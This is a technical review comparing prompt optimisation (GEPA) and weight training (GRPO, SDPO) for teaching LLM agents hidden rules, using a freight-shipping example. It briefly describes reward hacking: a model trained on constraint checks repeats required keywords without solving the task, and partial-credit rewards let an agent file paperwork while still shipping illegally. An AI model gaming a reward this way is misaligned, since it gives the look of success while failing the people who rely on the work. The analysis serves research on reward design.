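The design of the reward determines what the agent does when a rule conflicts with the task. The pass-or-fail reward in the Hamburg example, the simplest design, gives 0 both for an illegal booking and for no booking. An agent that can't find a legal way to ship the solvent therefore has no reason to give up rather than illegally book it on a plane.

Another option is to reward the fraction of constraints satisfied. In the Hamburg group, attempts that followed one rule would then score 0.5. Their advantage would be −0.21 instead of −0.58, while the attempt that broke both rules would get −1.88. Partial credit helps most when full success is rare. If the agent follows each rule 10% of the time, independently, it follows both only 1% of the time. Rewards would then differ within about 81% of groups of eight with partial credit, compared with about 8%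 under pass-or-fail scoring.

The drawback is that the agent can keep earning half marks by filing the declaration and then shipping the solvent by air. It may also neglect anything the reward leaves out. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on a weighted sum of constraint checks in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench. For one prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and include certain keywords in its answer. It repeated the keywords over and over instead of solving the problem.

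This also showed up in the benchmarks. Training raised one model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates the general quality of answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward model that judged the quality of the response. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30.

The trade-off may depend on which constraints the reward covers. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) averages two pass-or-fail scores, one from code that checks all the "hard" constraints, such as length and keywords, and one from a language model that checks all the "soft" ones, such as style. The two models trained this way showed no general loss of quality. However, the score is coarser than the fraction of constraints met, because a response that breaks one of five hard constraints loses all the credit for hard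 constraints.

A fixed penalty treats the task and the constraints separately. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, used one to train customer-service agents with GRPO. The agents had to limit their tool calls and the number of times they transferred a customer to a human. The reward was

*solved − λ₁ × (excess tool use − limit₁) − λ₂ × (transfers − limit₂)*

where *solved* is 1 or 0 and excess tool use is measured relative to a reference solution. The limits are the same for every attempt in a group, so they disappear when GRPO subtracts the mean. The agent gains by making fewer calls even when it is already well within the limit. With λ₁ = 2, saving half as many calls as the reference solution uses is worth as much as solving the customer's problem.

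The results fit that arithmetic. With the Qwen3-32B model, the untrained agent broke the tool limit in all three domains, and the trained agents met every limit. On retail tasks, however, accuracy fell from 45% to 30% with the looser penalty and to 12.5% with the stricter one. On airline tasks, accuracy fell from 15% to 0% with the stricter penalty, so that agent met the limit but solved no tasks.

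Under the strict penalty, the smaller Qwen3-8B agent still made 60 transfers per 100 conversations on airline tasks, twice the limit. The test sets had only 20 to 40 tasks, and these agents were baselines in a paper that presents a prompt optimiser. Dong and colleagues tried only two penalty settings, so a gentler one might have worked better.

### Penalties that adjust during training

The Lagrangian method replaces a fixed weight with one that responds to the agent's behaviour. The designer chooses an acceptable violation rate δ, and after each batch the trainer updates the penalty weight λ:

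*λ ← max(0, λ + β × (violation rate − δ))*

Here β sets how fast λ changes. If δ is 5%, β is 0.5 and the agent breaks the rule on 45% of attempts, λ rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until violations fall below 5%, then decreases, so training puts more weight on the task.

Lamb and colleagues tested this on agents with a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. The constraint is stated to the agent, which reads its remaining budget at every turn. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights on AppWorld and a simple grid world, and compared eleven objectives. They scored each objective by how far its success within budget fell short, on average, of the best method's at each budget size.

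| Reward | Treatment of an attempt that goes over budget | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Reward of 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | Reward of −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Learned penalty for going over | 7.46 |
| Dual | Learned penalty, plus one that grows with the overspend | 2.92 |

The learned penalty did poorly alone, probably because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If all eight attempts go over budget, they all lose the same λ, and the subtraction cancels the penalty however large λ has become. Dual avoids this by penalising large overspends more than small ones, so the attempts' penalties still differ. That wouldn't help with solvent, because every attempt that sends it by air breaks the rule to the same degree. A learned penalty would have no effect until at least one attempt in the group went by sea.

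The rewards also rank outcomes differently. Lamb and colleagues capped the learned penalties so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. That ranking is sensible when the budget limits tokens but dangerous when it limits solvent. Gate-Neg ranks any failure within budget above any violation, and it generally produced the most compliant agents, though they succeeded at fewer tasks. No reward produced perfect compliance, and the researchers advise anyone with a strict budget to enforce it with a cutoff as well. Most of their comparisons used one training seed, so the small gap between Gate and Dual could easily be noise.

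With several constraints, the order in which the reward and penalties are combined and normalised also matters. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that adding the penalties to the reward and then dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts the weight given to each. For example, raising the penalty for air freight changes the standard deviation, which also changes the influence of the declaration rule. They instead normalise the task reward and each penalty separately before combining them. This made training more stable in a grid world, simulated driving and mathematics, but they didn't test it on tool-using agents.

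### Crediting the right step

In the Hamburg group, three attempts filed the declaration correctly and then failed by choosing air. GRPO lowered the probability of everything in those attempts, including the declaration. This is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of the subject, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then takes dozens of correct actions, which receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

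Comparing attempts partly solves this problem. Five of the eight attempts filed a declaration, and their advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73. The three that skipped it add up to −1.73. The update therefore favours filing overall, even though it penalised three correct declarations. In a job with thirty decisions, the credit for each one also includes noise from the other twenty-nine, so the trainer needs more attempts to average it out. Comparing attempts cannot separate actions that always occur together. If the agent always emails the customer after filing a declaration, the email gets the same credit as the filing.

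Scoring individual steps assigns credit more precisely. *DeepSeekMath* tested this by having a second model score each step of a solution. Each token's advantage was then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so a mistake no longer counted against the steps that came after it. This method did better on two mathematics benchmarks than scoring only the final answer. Scoring a freight agent's steps would require somebody to know which ones were right, and nobody would know that if the constraint were hidden from the developer as well as the agent.

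GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but when an agent makes several separate model calls, the later calls receive different inputs in each attempt. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO to this case. The method runs the whole program several times, then groups calls by their role and order, such as every first call to the transport module. Each call gets the reward of its whole run. If a run ended early and has no call for a group, the method can fill the gap by repeating another call from that group.

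The comparison within a group is then less fair. One transport call may have followed good paperwork and another bad paperwork, so their rewards differ for reasons unrelated to transport. GEPA's reflection model could tell the two cases apart by reading the customs error.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning allows training to change every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

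*W′ = W + BA*

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for training, because the trainer stores gradients and related records only for the adapter. It doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a rare success. It also makes the result easier to manage, because a company can keep one copy of the model with a separate adapter for each customer, and removing an adapter restores the original behaviour exactly. Each call in an agent can also have its own adapter, but in the experiments by Ziems and colleagues all the calls shared one, so an update based on the transport call also changed the weights used for the paperwork call.

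A LoRA adapter can represent fewer changes than full fine-tuning, but this may not matter much for learning constraints. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so 7,000 rollouts supply at most 7,000 bits, which even a small adapter can store. Having enough capacity doesn't mean that LoRA learns as fast as full fine-tuning, so a poor result with LoRA doesn't prove that full fine-tuning would also have failed.

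## What theory says about trials and combinations

A method that learns a hidden rule gets some of the information from the model's existing knowledge, which includes a fair amount about solvents and customs. The rest must come from the results of attempts, and theory can put an upper bound on how much information each attempt supplies.

### How much one result can carry

A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the freight company handles ten kinds of goods, and each kind must go either by sea or by air, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rulebooks. If all of them are equally likely, an agent needs at least ten results on average to identify the right one, because each result can at best halve the list of candidates. The agent can reach this minimum by shipping one kind of goods per order.

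Most attempts are less informative. Suppose every order contains all ten kinds, and the booking system accepts it only if all ten choices are right. The first guess then succeeds with probability 1/1,024. Because failure is almost certain, the result supplies only about 0.011 bits on average, and an agent that tried the rulebooks one by one would need about 512 attempts. If the system marked each choice right or wrong, one attempt would be enough, because the agent could reverse the wrong choices. A sentence stating the whole rulebook would also give the agent all ten correct choices at once.

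*LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares the maximum information that each kind of feedback could carry. A score from 1 to 10 can carry at most about 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17,600 bits. An agent could learn far less than that about the rule, since most of those bits would encode wording. But the freight agent needs only ten bits, and a short reply can supply them if the evaluator knows the rules.

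### A formal model of learning from feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into theorems. In each round of its model, the agent picks an action from a finite set and reads some feedback, but never sees the reward the action earns. A hidden hypothesis, such as "hazardous goods go by sea", determines both the feedback and the reward. The paper measures failure by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with always taking the best action.

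The results rest on three assumptions:

- The agent can work out what reward any action would earn under any given hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among its candidates.
- The agent has a verifier, which checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback on an action. It works like a unit test, ruling hypotheses out without proving any of them true.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

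Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension". Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of actions in which, before each action, at least two hypotheses fit the earlier feedback but imply different rewards for that action. They work out how this number grows when the agent must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S options at each step. The last column below applies their results to five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

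| Feedback | Growth | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| First wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| The full correct sequence | 1 | 1 |

Most of the reduction in trials comes from learning where the first mistake is, which lets the agent solve one step at a time. For a freight agent, "rejected at step 3" could be nearly as useful as a full explanation.

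Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from feedback text is no harder than learning from rewards if the verifier can use the text to tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Ignoring some slowly growing terms, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

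This guarantee doesn't cover GEPA. In Battleship and Minesweeper, an LLM-based version of HELiX beat a baseline that forms one hypothesis and acts on it, and the researchers conjecture that the baseline has no general guarantee. GEPA is closer to the baseline, since its reflection model writes one revision from a few failures and nothing makes the agent seek out the order that would show whether the solvent or Singapore caused a rejection.

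The third assumption is also demanding. If the verifier makes systematic errors of average size Δ, the regret bound gains a term of order √Δ in every round, and more data won't remove that term. A reflection model that consistently misreads "error 41" makes this kind of systematic error.

The dimension can also overstate how hard a problem is. If the feedback always identifies the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards, the dimension can be infinite, even though HELiX solves the problem after one round.

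### Feedback text can train weights too

This theory applies whether the agent stores what it learns in a prompt or in weights. GRPO discards the feedback text, but other reinforcement learning methods use it.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, argue that the main limitation is the use of a single number as feedback, "not RL per se". In their method, SDPO, the model attempts a task and the environment returns text, such as a division-by-zero error. The trainer shows the same model the task again with the error message and recomputes the probability of every token in the original attempt. Tokens that become less likely were probably part of the mistake. The trainer then adjusts the weights to bring the model's probabilities without the message closer to its probabilities with the message.

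On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated attempts.

Some of SDPO's advantage seems to come from better credit assignment rather than from extra information. It also beat GRPO when the environment returned only scores, by 70.2% to 66.6% across science questions and tool use, because it used successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. But on tool use, the task closest to an agent's job, SDPO was 0.8 points ahead of GRPO with one model and 2.9 points behind with the other after five hours of training.

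Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, studied a model that makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the second attempt but barely changed the first, so it would be of little use to a freight company that wants the first booking to be right.

One of their remedies trains the model to produce its improved second answer on the first try. It compares each second answer's reward with the average for first answers, because comparing second answers only with each other would leave no signal if critiques made them all correct, as in an unmixed GRPO group. Their other method trains the model to predict the critique. Both outperformed GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. None of those tasks requires learning a company's hidden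 rules, so it is still unknown how quickly either method would train a freight rule into the model's weights.

Critiques can also speed up reinforcement learning that trains a policy to write prompts. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that adding them to training cut the steps to convergence by more than half. The paper explains this with an inequality, assumed without proof, stating that critiques carry much more information about the best action. A prompt optimiser can also do badly without detailed feedback, as ReAPO did on calendar scheduling when it received only the overall score. Comparing GEPA with textual feedback to GRPO without it therefore can't show whether an agent learns rules faster in its prompt or in its weights.

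### Counting combinations

N conditions give 2^N − 1 combinations, so the eight condition codes in Shahmansoori's logistics vocabulary give 255: 8 single conditions, 28 pairs and 219 larger sets. At three training orders per combination, covering the single conditions takes 24 orders and covering all 255 combinations takes 765.

An agent trained only on single conditions can miss most of the information about how to handle combinations. Suppose there are eight conditions, which form 255 combinations if we include each condition alone, and each combination has one of four equally likely answers. Each answer is then worth two bits, so the full table contains 510 bits, and the eight single-condition answers supply 16 of them. If the other answers are independent of those eight, no method of writing prompts or updating weights can recover the remaining 494 bits from the training data.

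Real rules usually have some structure, which makes the gap much smaller. If a strict priority order decides every conflict, the agent needs only the eight answers and the order. Eight conditions have 40,320 possible orders, so the order adds at most 15.3 bits.

| How the rules relate | Example | What the agent needs besides the atomic rules |
|---|---|---|
| They govern separate decisions | Hazardous + EU | Nothing more |
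| They conflict, with a fixed priority | Hazardous + express | The priority order |
| The combination is an exception | Hazardous + refrigerated, below | The exception |
| Answers are arbitrary | Answers set by a hash function | The answer for every combination |

If every pair of conditions conflicts, an agent could learn a complete priority order from the 28 pairs and use it to work out the 219 larger sets. This works only if adding a third condition never reverses the order of the other two.

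Suppose refrigerated goods go by air and hazardous goods by sea, but goods that are both must go by road in a special lorry. Neither atomic rule involves road transport, so no ranking of the two can produce the right answer. The agent needs to see such an order, read the exception somewhere, or know it already.

### When the parts are enough

Research on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, gives more exact conditions. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) considers inputs that combine one part from a set A with one from a set B. Under its assumptions, the number of training examples needed can grow with |A| + |B| instead of |A| × |B|. For 20 kinds of goods and 30 destinations, that means about 50 examples instead of 600. The training data must contain every part and show how the rest of the input combines with it.

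*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition that is easier to apply to freight. It treats data as generated by small modules, each depending on only a few inputs. A new combination is predictable if the inputs each module needs have already occurred together in some training example. The paper deals with images and captions. In one example, a model can depict a peacock eating rice if it has already learned what eating rice looks like from images of a chicken doing so.

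Suppose the freight rules have a transport module that depends on hazard and speed, and a paperwork module that depends only on destination. An agent that has booked hazardous express goods to Canada and ordinary goods to France has the evidence it needs to book hazardous express goods to France, even though that combination is new. An agent trained on one condition at a time lacks that evidence because it has never booked goods that were both hazardous and express.

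The condition also implies that exceptions require more evidence. If no module depends on more than two of the eight conditions, the 8 single conditions and 28 pairs provide enough evidence for all 255 sets. An exception that depends on three conditions requires at least one triple as well. Consistent with this, *Learning by Analogy* finds that models with sparser interactions between their parts generalise better to new combinations.

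*A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (2024) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for compositional generalization. Such theorems show that no learner does well on every possible problem, so success on new combinations depends on assumptions that suit the task. In most of Shahmansoori's tasks, a hash function sets the answers, which leaves no pattern for an assumption to exploit.

A model can have enough evidence and still not use it. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) gives sufficient conditions for generalisation that cover both the range of the training data and the architecture of the model. A model might apply only one freight rule even when the prompt contains both. A trained network might have learned a shortcut that works for single conditions but fails for pairs. Only experiments can show how often either happens.

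### PRECEPT's coverage theorem

The proof that PRECEPT can construct a candidate answer for every combination mostly consists of counting them. The designer's ranking has three tiers, and a rule that is alone in the highest tier decides the answer for the whole combination. Ties, which go to a language model, are common with so few tiers. The eight logistics codes comprise one safety code, four regions and three preferences such as speed and cost. If all four regions share the middle tier, 163 of the 255 combinations have a single highest-ranking condition, and the other 92 go to the language model. (Some of these, such as an order for both Asia and Europe, may never occur.)

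Taking the answer from the highest tier works when rules compete for a single choice, such as which port to use, but not when they govern separate decisions. For hazardous goods going to the EU, the agent would follow only the safety rule and book by sea without filing a declaration. PRECEPT can also pass the whole stack of rules to the language model, which might keep the declaration, but then the answer no longer comes from a deterministic rule.

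### PRECEPT's numerical models

Shahmansoori also derives formulas for how well PRECEPT should perform compared with agents that store lessons as text. None of these formulas models policy-gradient training. The paper's claim that PRECEPT is 33 times more sample-efficient than reinforcement learning comes from dividing the assumed 100 encounters by three.

The first formula gives coverage, the share of condition keys that the agent has met in training. A key is a whole set of conditions stored as one entry. If T orders arrive at random and all E keys are equally likely, the expected coverage is

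*C = 1 − (1 − 1/E)^T*

With 17 keys and 51 orders, the formula gives 95.5% coverage. The same 51 orders would cover only 18% of 255 keys. The formula holds for any learner when the orders are random. A schedule that gave each of the 17 keys three orders would cover all of them.

For tasks that require a learned rule, Shahmansoori multiplies coverage by the probability that the agent learned the rule within its allowed retries, and then by α, the probability that it retrieves and applies the rule correctly. The first two factors are the same for both kinds of agent, so the predicted advantage comes entirely from α. Shahmansoori sets α at 0.85 for exact lookup and 0.50 for text memory with one condition, and assumes that text memory gets worse as conditions are added:

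*α(N) = 0.50 × p^(N−1)*

Here p is the probability of handling each further condition correctly, which Shahmansoori sets at 0.75. The formula treats errors on different conditions as independent. Recomputing it gives the following results, with a higher value of p for comparison:

| Conditions | Exact lookup | Text memory, p = 0.75 | Advantage | Advantage if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
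| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.0 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 5.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 22.6 times | 2.7 times |

The 22.6-fold advantage therefore depends heavily on p. Shahmansoori calls the chosen values illustrative and tests other values of 0.85 and 0.50, which give advantages of 16.7 to 31.6 times at ten conditions, but keeps p at 0.75 throughout. The advantage also depends on the assumption that conditions are independent, which may fail because a model that understands an order may get every condition right, while misreading it may cause several errors together. Shahmansoori allows for this by multiplying the exponent by a correlation factor. With a factor of one half, the advantage at ten conditions falls to 6.2 times.

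PRECEPT's measured advantage at five conditions was smaller than the formula's 5.4 times. After three training encounters per key, it got 92.5% of logistics tasks right on the first try, 1.5 times the 60.0% for Full Reflexion, a text-memory agent. On software integration tasks, it got 100%, 2.6 times Full Reflexion's 38.3%. First-try scores include lucky guesses, which narrow the ratio, so this isn't a clean test of the formula, but it suggests that nobody should use the formula to predict results at ten conditions.

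The constant 0.85 for exact lookup also applies only to keys already in the table. Looking up a ten-condition key is as reliable as looking up a single-condition key, but the agent must first have stored that key, and ten conditions can form 1,023 different keys.

The 64-fold advantage concerns rule drift. PRECEPT deletes a rule after two failures in a row. Shahmansoori gives the chance that an outdated rule survives two encounters as (1 − d)², where d is the probability that the agent detects each failure. Shahmansoori assumes that d is 0.95 for PRECEPT and 0.60 for a text-memory agent, so the chances of survival are 0.0025 and 0.16, a ratio of 64.

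However, (1 − d)² is the probability that the agent misses both failures. The agent deletes a rule only if it detects both, so the rule's chance of surviving two encounters is 1 − d², assuming that detections are independent. With the same assumed detection rates, that chance is 0.0975 for PRECEPT and 0.64 for an agent with the lower detection rate and the same deletion rule, so the advantage falls from 64 times to about 6.6. The published formula also implies that raising the deletion threshold from two failures to three would remove outdated rules more reliably by the time the threshold is reached, even though PRECEPT would then have to detect three failures instead of two.

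## Experiments comparing the two on the same rollout budget

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA and GRPO directly by running both on the same six tasks with the same model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on every task, while GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA's budget was capped to match that of MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples together. GRPO's larger budget gave it an advantage, but only GEPA could use the evaluator's text as feedback.

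### GEPA and GRPO on six tasks

In HotpotQA and HoVer, the agent searches for documents. IFBench and PUPA involve constraints. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA with merging | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 28.23 | 3,593 |
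| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 86.26 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 52.40 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks and led by about 6 points on average. Almost all of that lead comes from the two document-search tasks, where GEPA was ahead by 19.00 and 13.66 points. On the other four tasks, its average lead was 0.65 points. Developers whose agents search for documents have a good reason to try GEPA first, but the two methods performed similarly overall on constraints and mathematics.

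GRPO's lead on AIME was also modest in absolute terms. The test has 30 problems, and the researchers ran each one five times, so 38% against 32% means 57 correct answers against 48. Still, training the weights could plausibly work better here. Advice in a prompt gives only limited help to a small model that struggles with competition mathematics, while training can make the model's better lines of reasoning more frequent.

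None of the six tasks requires an agent to follow a company's rules over a long series of tool calls. The systems make a few model calls in a fixed order, so applying these results to a freight agent takes some extrapolation.

### Where "35 times fewer" comes from

The figure comes from IFBench, where GRPO's full run used 24,000 rollouts, about 35 times the 678 that GEPA needed to find its best prompt. But GEPA's run continued to 3,593 rollouts, and a developer watching it at rollout 678 couldn't have known that nothing better would turn up. GRPO's best version may also have appeared long before the end of its 500-step run, since the researchers tested its progress every 20 steps so that they could stop early. When full runs are compared, GRPO used 6.7 times as many rollouts as GEPA on IFBench, and between 3.4 and 13 times as many across the six tasks.

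The counting also puts GEPA at a disadvantage because its totals include validation, while GRPO's 24,000 rollouts are all training attempts (500 steps of 48). Checking GRPO 25 times on IFBench's 300 selection tasks would add 7,500 rollouts. If only training rollouts count, GEPA needed 33 to 304 times fewer than GRPO to reach its best prompts. On one task, it matched GRPO's best validation score after six training rollouts, the number used for a single edit.

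Agrawal and colleagues suggest that smaller validation sets would further reduce the number of rollouts GEPA needs. That could be risky, because the small-batch test is a poor predictor of whether an edit helps. In *AdaGEPA*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 458 edits that had passed this test in runs of GEPA and several variants on AIME, LiveBench-Math and IFBench. On the full validation set, 233 of the edits improved on their parent prompt, 54 made no difference and 171 made things worse. The size of an edit's gain on three examples was almost unrelated to its gain on the full set (correlation 0.076). An edit that fixes three freight orders therefore has only a slightly better than even chance of improving on its parent prompt across the full set, and GEPA needs its validation rollouts to identify the edits that do.

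### IFBench and PUPA

Agrawal and colleagues ran a rare direct comparison of the two methods on unseen constraints. They tested on IFBench and took the training and selection tasks from a separate collection, IF-RLVR Train. GRPO scored 1.02 points below the starting prompt, and GEPA scored 1.71 points above it.

The 2.73-point gap between them equals about eight of the 294 test requests. With a test of that size, random variation in which requests are included gives each score a standard error of up to 2.8 points. The variation between GEPA runs that Zhao and colleagues measured adds to the uncertainty. These results are quite compatible with neither method having learned anything that helps with new constraints.

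Merging hurt GEPA's performance on unfamiliar constraints, where the prompts it chose scored 8.67 points lower than the starting prompt. A failed search can't explain the drop. The starting prompt is always in GEPA's pool, so the chosen prompts must have done at least as well on the 300 selection tasks, which had familiar constraints. Selecting prompts on familiar constraints evidently gives little protection against failure on new ones. GRPO faced the same risk, since its validation tasks also came from the familiar collection.

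In PUPA, the rule against leaking personal details stays the same from training to test. GRPO gained 5.84 points over the starting prompt and GEPA gained 11.03. The score averages answer quality with privacy, so GEPA's larger gain could come from leaking less or from giving better answers.

GEPA's lead on the constraint tasks also depends on how it chooses prompts. GEPA lost to GRPO on PUPA when it used merging, beam search or a rule that always revised the best prompt. Of these three versions, only the one with beam search beat GRPO on IFBench. On the document-search tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, every version of GEPA beat GRPO.

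Later results on unseen constraints are more encouraging, at least for larger models. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept IFBench's constraints out of training in the same way and tested six prompt optimisers on five models. The starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", averaged 44.80%. With 250 rollouts, their optimiser, BudgetAPO, reached 52.00%, and another, aPSF, reached 52.85%.

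BudgetAPO's gain was 12.75 points on the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model but only about 1 point on Ministral-8B. GEPA's gains in the earlier experiments fit this pattern, at 1.71 points for Qwen3 8B and 4.93 for GPT-4.1 mini. Perhaps a small model can't make much use of advice about handling constraints. If so, Qwen3 8B was an unlucky choice for this comparison, and we can't infer much about larger models from the near-tie on IFBench.

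Liu and colleagues also tried each optimised prompt on tasks it was not written for, where it lowered the score by 0.3 points on average. The exceptions were IFBench and CollIE, another benchmark of constrained writing, where prompts optimised for one raised scores on the other, with gains of 12 and 19 points. Those prompts probably gave the model a general habit of checking its answer against the request.

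### Was GRPO at its best?

The GRPO setup was reasonable but not exhaustively tuned. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16, with 12 attempts at each of four tasks per step. They tuned by hand, trying several values of the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and the limit on gradient size. Their main results give one score per method and task, without error bars, so readers can't distinguish an unlucky GRPO run from a weak method.

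The description also doesn't make clear how often GRPO updated the weights. The trainer accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the training run, GRPO updated the weights 25 times, but if each step is a single attempt, it updated them about 1,200 times.

To check whether full fine-tuning would do better than LoRA, Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer in which the model writes just one search query. They used groups of 16 attempts and eight GPUs. GEPA led by a similar margin, so LoRA probably doesn't explain GRPO's poor results on document search. Difficulty in crediting the right call probably doesn't explain them either, since only one call needed training. The check doesn't cover IFBench or PUPA. GRPO may be able to do better on IFBench, since Pyatkin and colleagues used it to raise another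 model's score there by 19 points.

GEPA used Qwen3 8B for both the tasks and the reflection, without help from a stronger model. It made only 17 reflection calls in the IFBench run and 64 in the HotpotQA run.

### What the feedback text was worth

GEPA's biggest leads came on the tasks with the most helpful feedback. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the feedback text listed the documents the agent still had to find.

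The feedback on IFBench added less, because each request already stated its constraints. On PUPA, the feedback only split the score into its two parts, yet GEPA still scored 5.19 points higher than reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence in the experiment that GEPA's advantage doesn't depend entirely on informative feedback. But even there, the reflection model had access to the full record of each attempt.

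Weight training can also use feedback text, as SDPO does when it trains a model on its own rereading of a failed attempt. To separate the benefit of the text from that of judging each token, Hübotter and colleagues ran a version of SDPO that averages the token judgements so that each attempt gets a single number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO on programming problems, which means the feedback itself was useful.

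Error messages worked best when combined with successful attempts. After 60 training steps, models reached 39.9% accuracy when trained with only error messages, 42.6% with only their own successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. A freight agent, for example, would train on both the rejection notice for one solvent shipment and the record of another that went through.

SDPO can also learn before the first success, which GRPO can't. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming questions that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They compared SDPO with repeated sampling and with a conversation in which the model could read its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

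The comparison with the conversation is especially relevant because both methods received the same kind of feedback, but one used it to update the weights and the other kept it in the model's input. Updating the weights worked better. However, a growing transcript of failures is a crude way to use text, and GEPA's reflection model would have condensed it into a few rules.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A model that can't work out what an error message means won't benefit much from training on that feedback.

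Song and colleagues compared weight training with Feedback Descent, which optimises text and leaves the weights unchanged. Like GEPA, it learns from written feedback. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. The last column below gives results for the better of their two methods for training weights with critiques. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which speakers always lie. The two writing benchmarks are scored from 1 to 10.

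| Task | Untrained model | GRPO | Feedback Descent | Weight training with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 5.30 | 6.71 |

On the puzzles, Feedback Descent achieved nothing, while training the weights with critiques reached more than twice GRPO's accuracy. In some examples, critiques helped the model stop a bad habit that can persist under ordinary reinforcement learning, such as declaring every problem impossible. When the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, their self-distillation method did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500.

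Song and colleagues take this as evidence for optimising weights instead of text. That seems right for the puzzles, which Llama could barely solve, because better wording didn't give it the missing skill. On LitBench, where the model writes stories for a judge whose preferences it has to discover, Feedback Descent beat GRPO by 1.42 points. Critique-based weight training still came first, but its lead over Feedback Descent was much smaller than on the puzzles. A freight rule is more like the judge's preferences than a logic puzzle, because an agent that knows solvent goes by sea can easily book a ship.

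These experiments weaken any simple claim that text feedback favours updating prompts over updating weights. They do not show how GEPA would compare with SDPO or critique-based training on the same constraints, with the same feedback and number of rollouts.

### Very small budgets

A few thousand rollouts may still be too many for a company that pays for every call. Liu and colleagues gave each prompt optimiser 250 calls to the model under test and ran it on every combination of seven tasks, five models and three seeds. GEPA used up the budget and returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its 105 runs.

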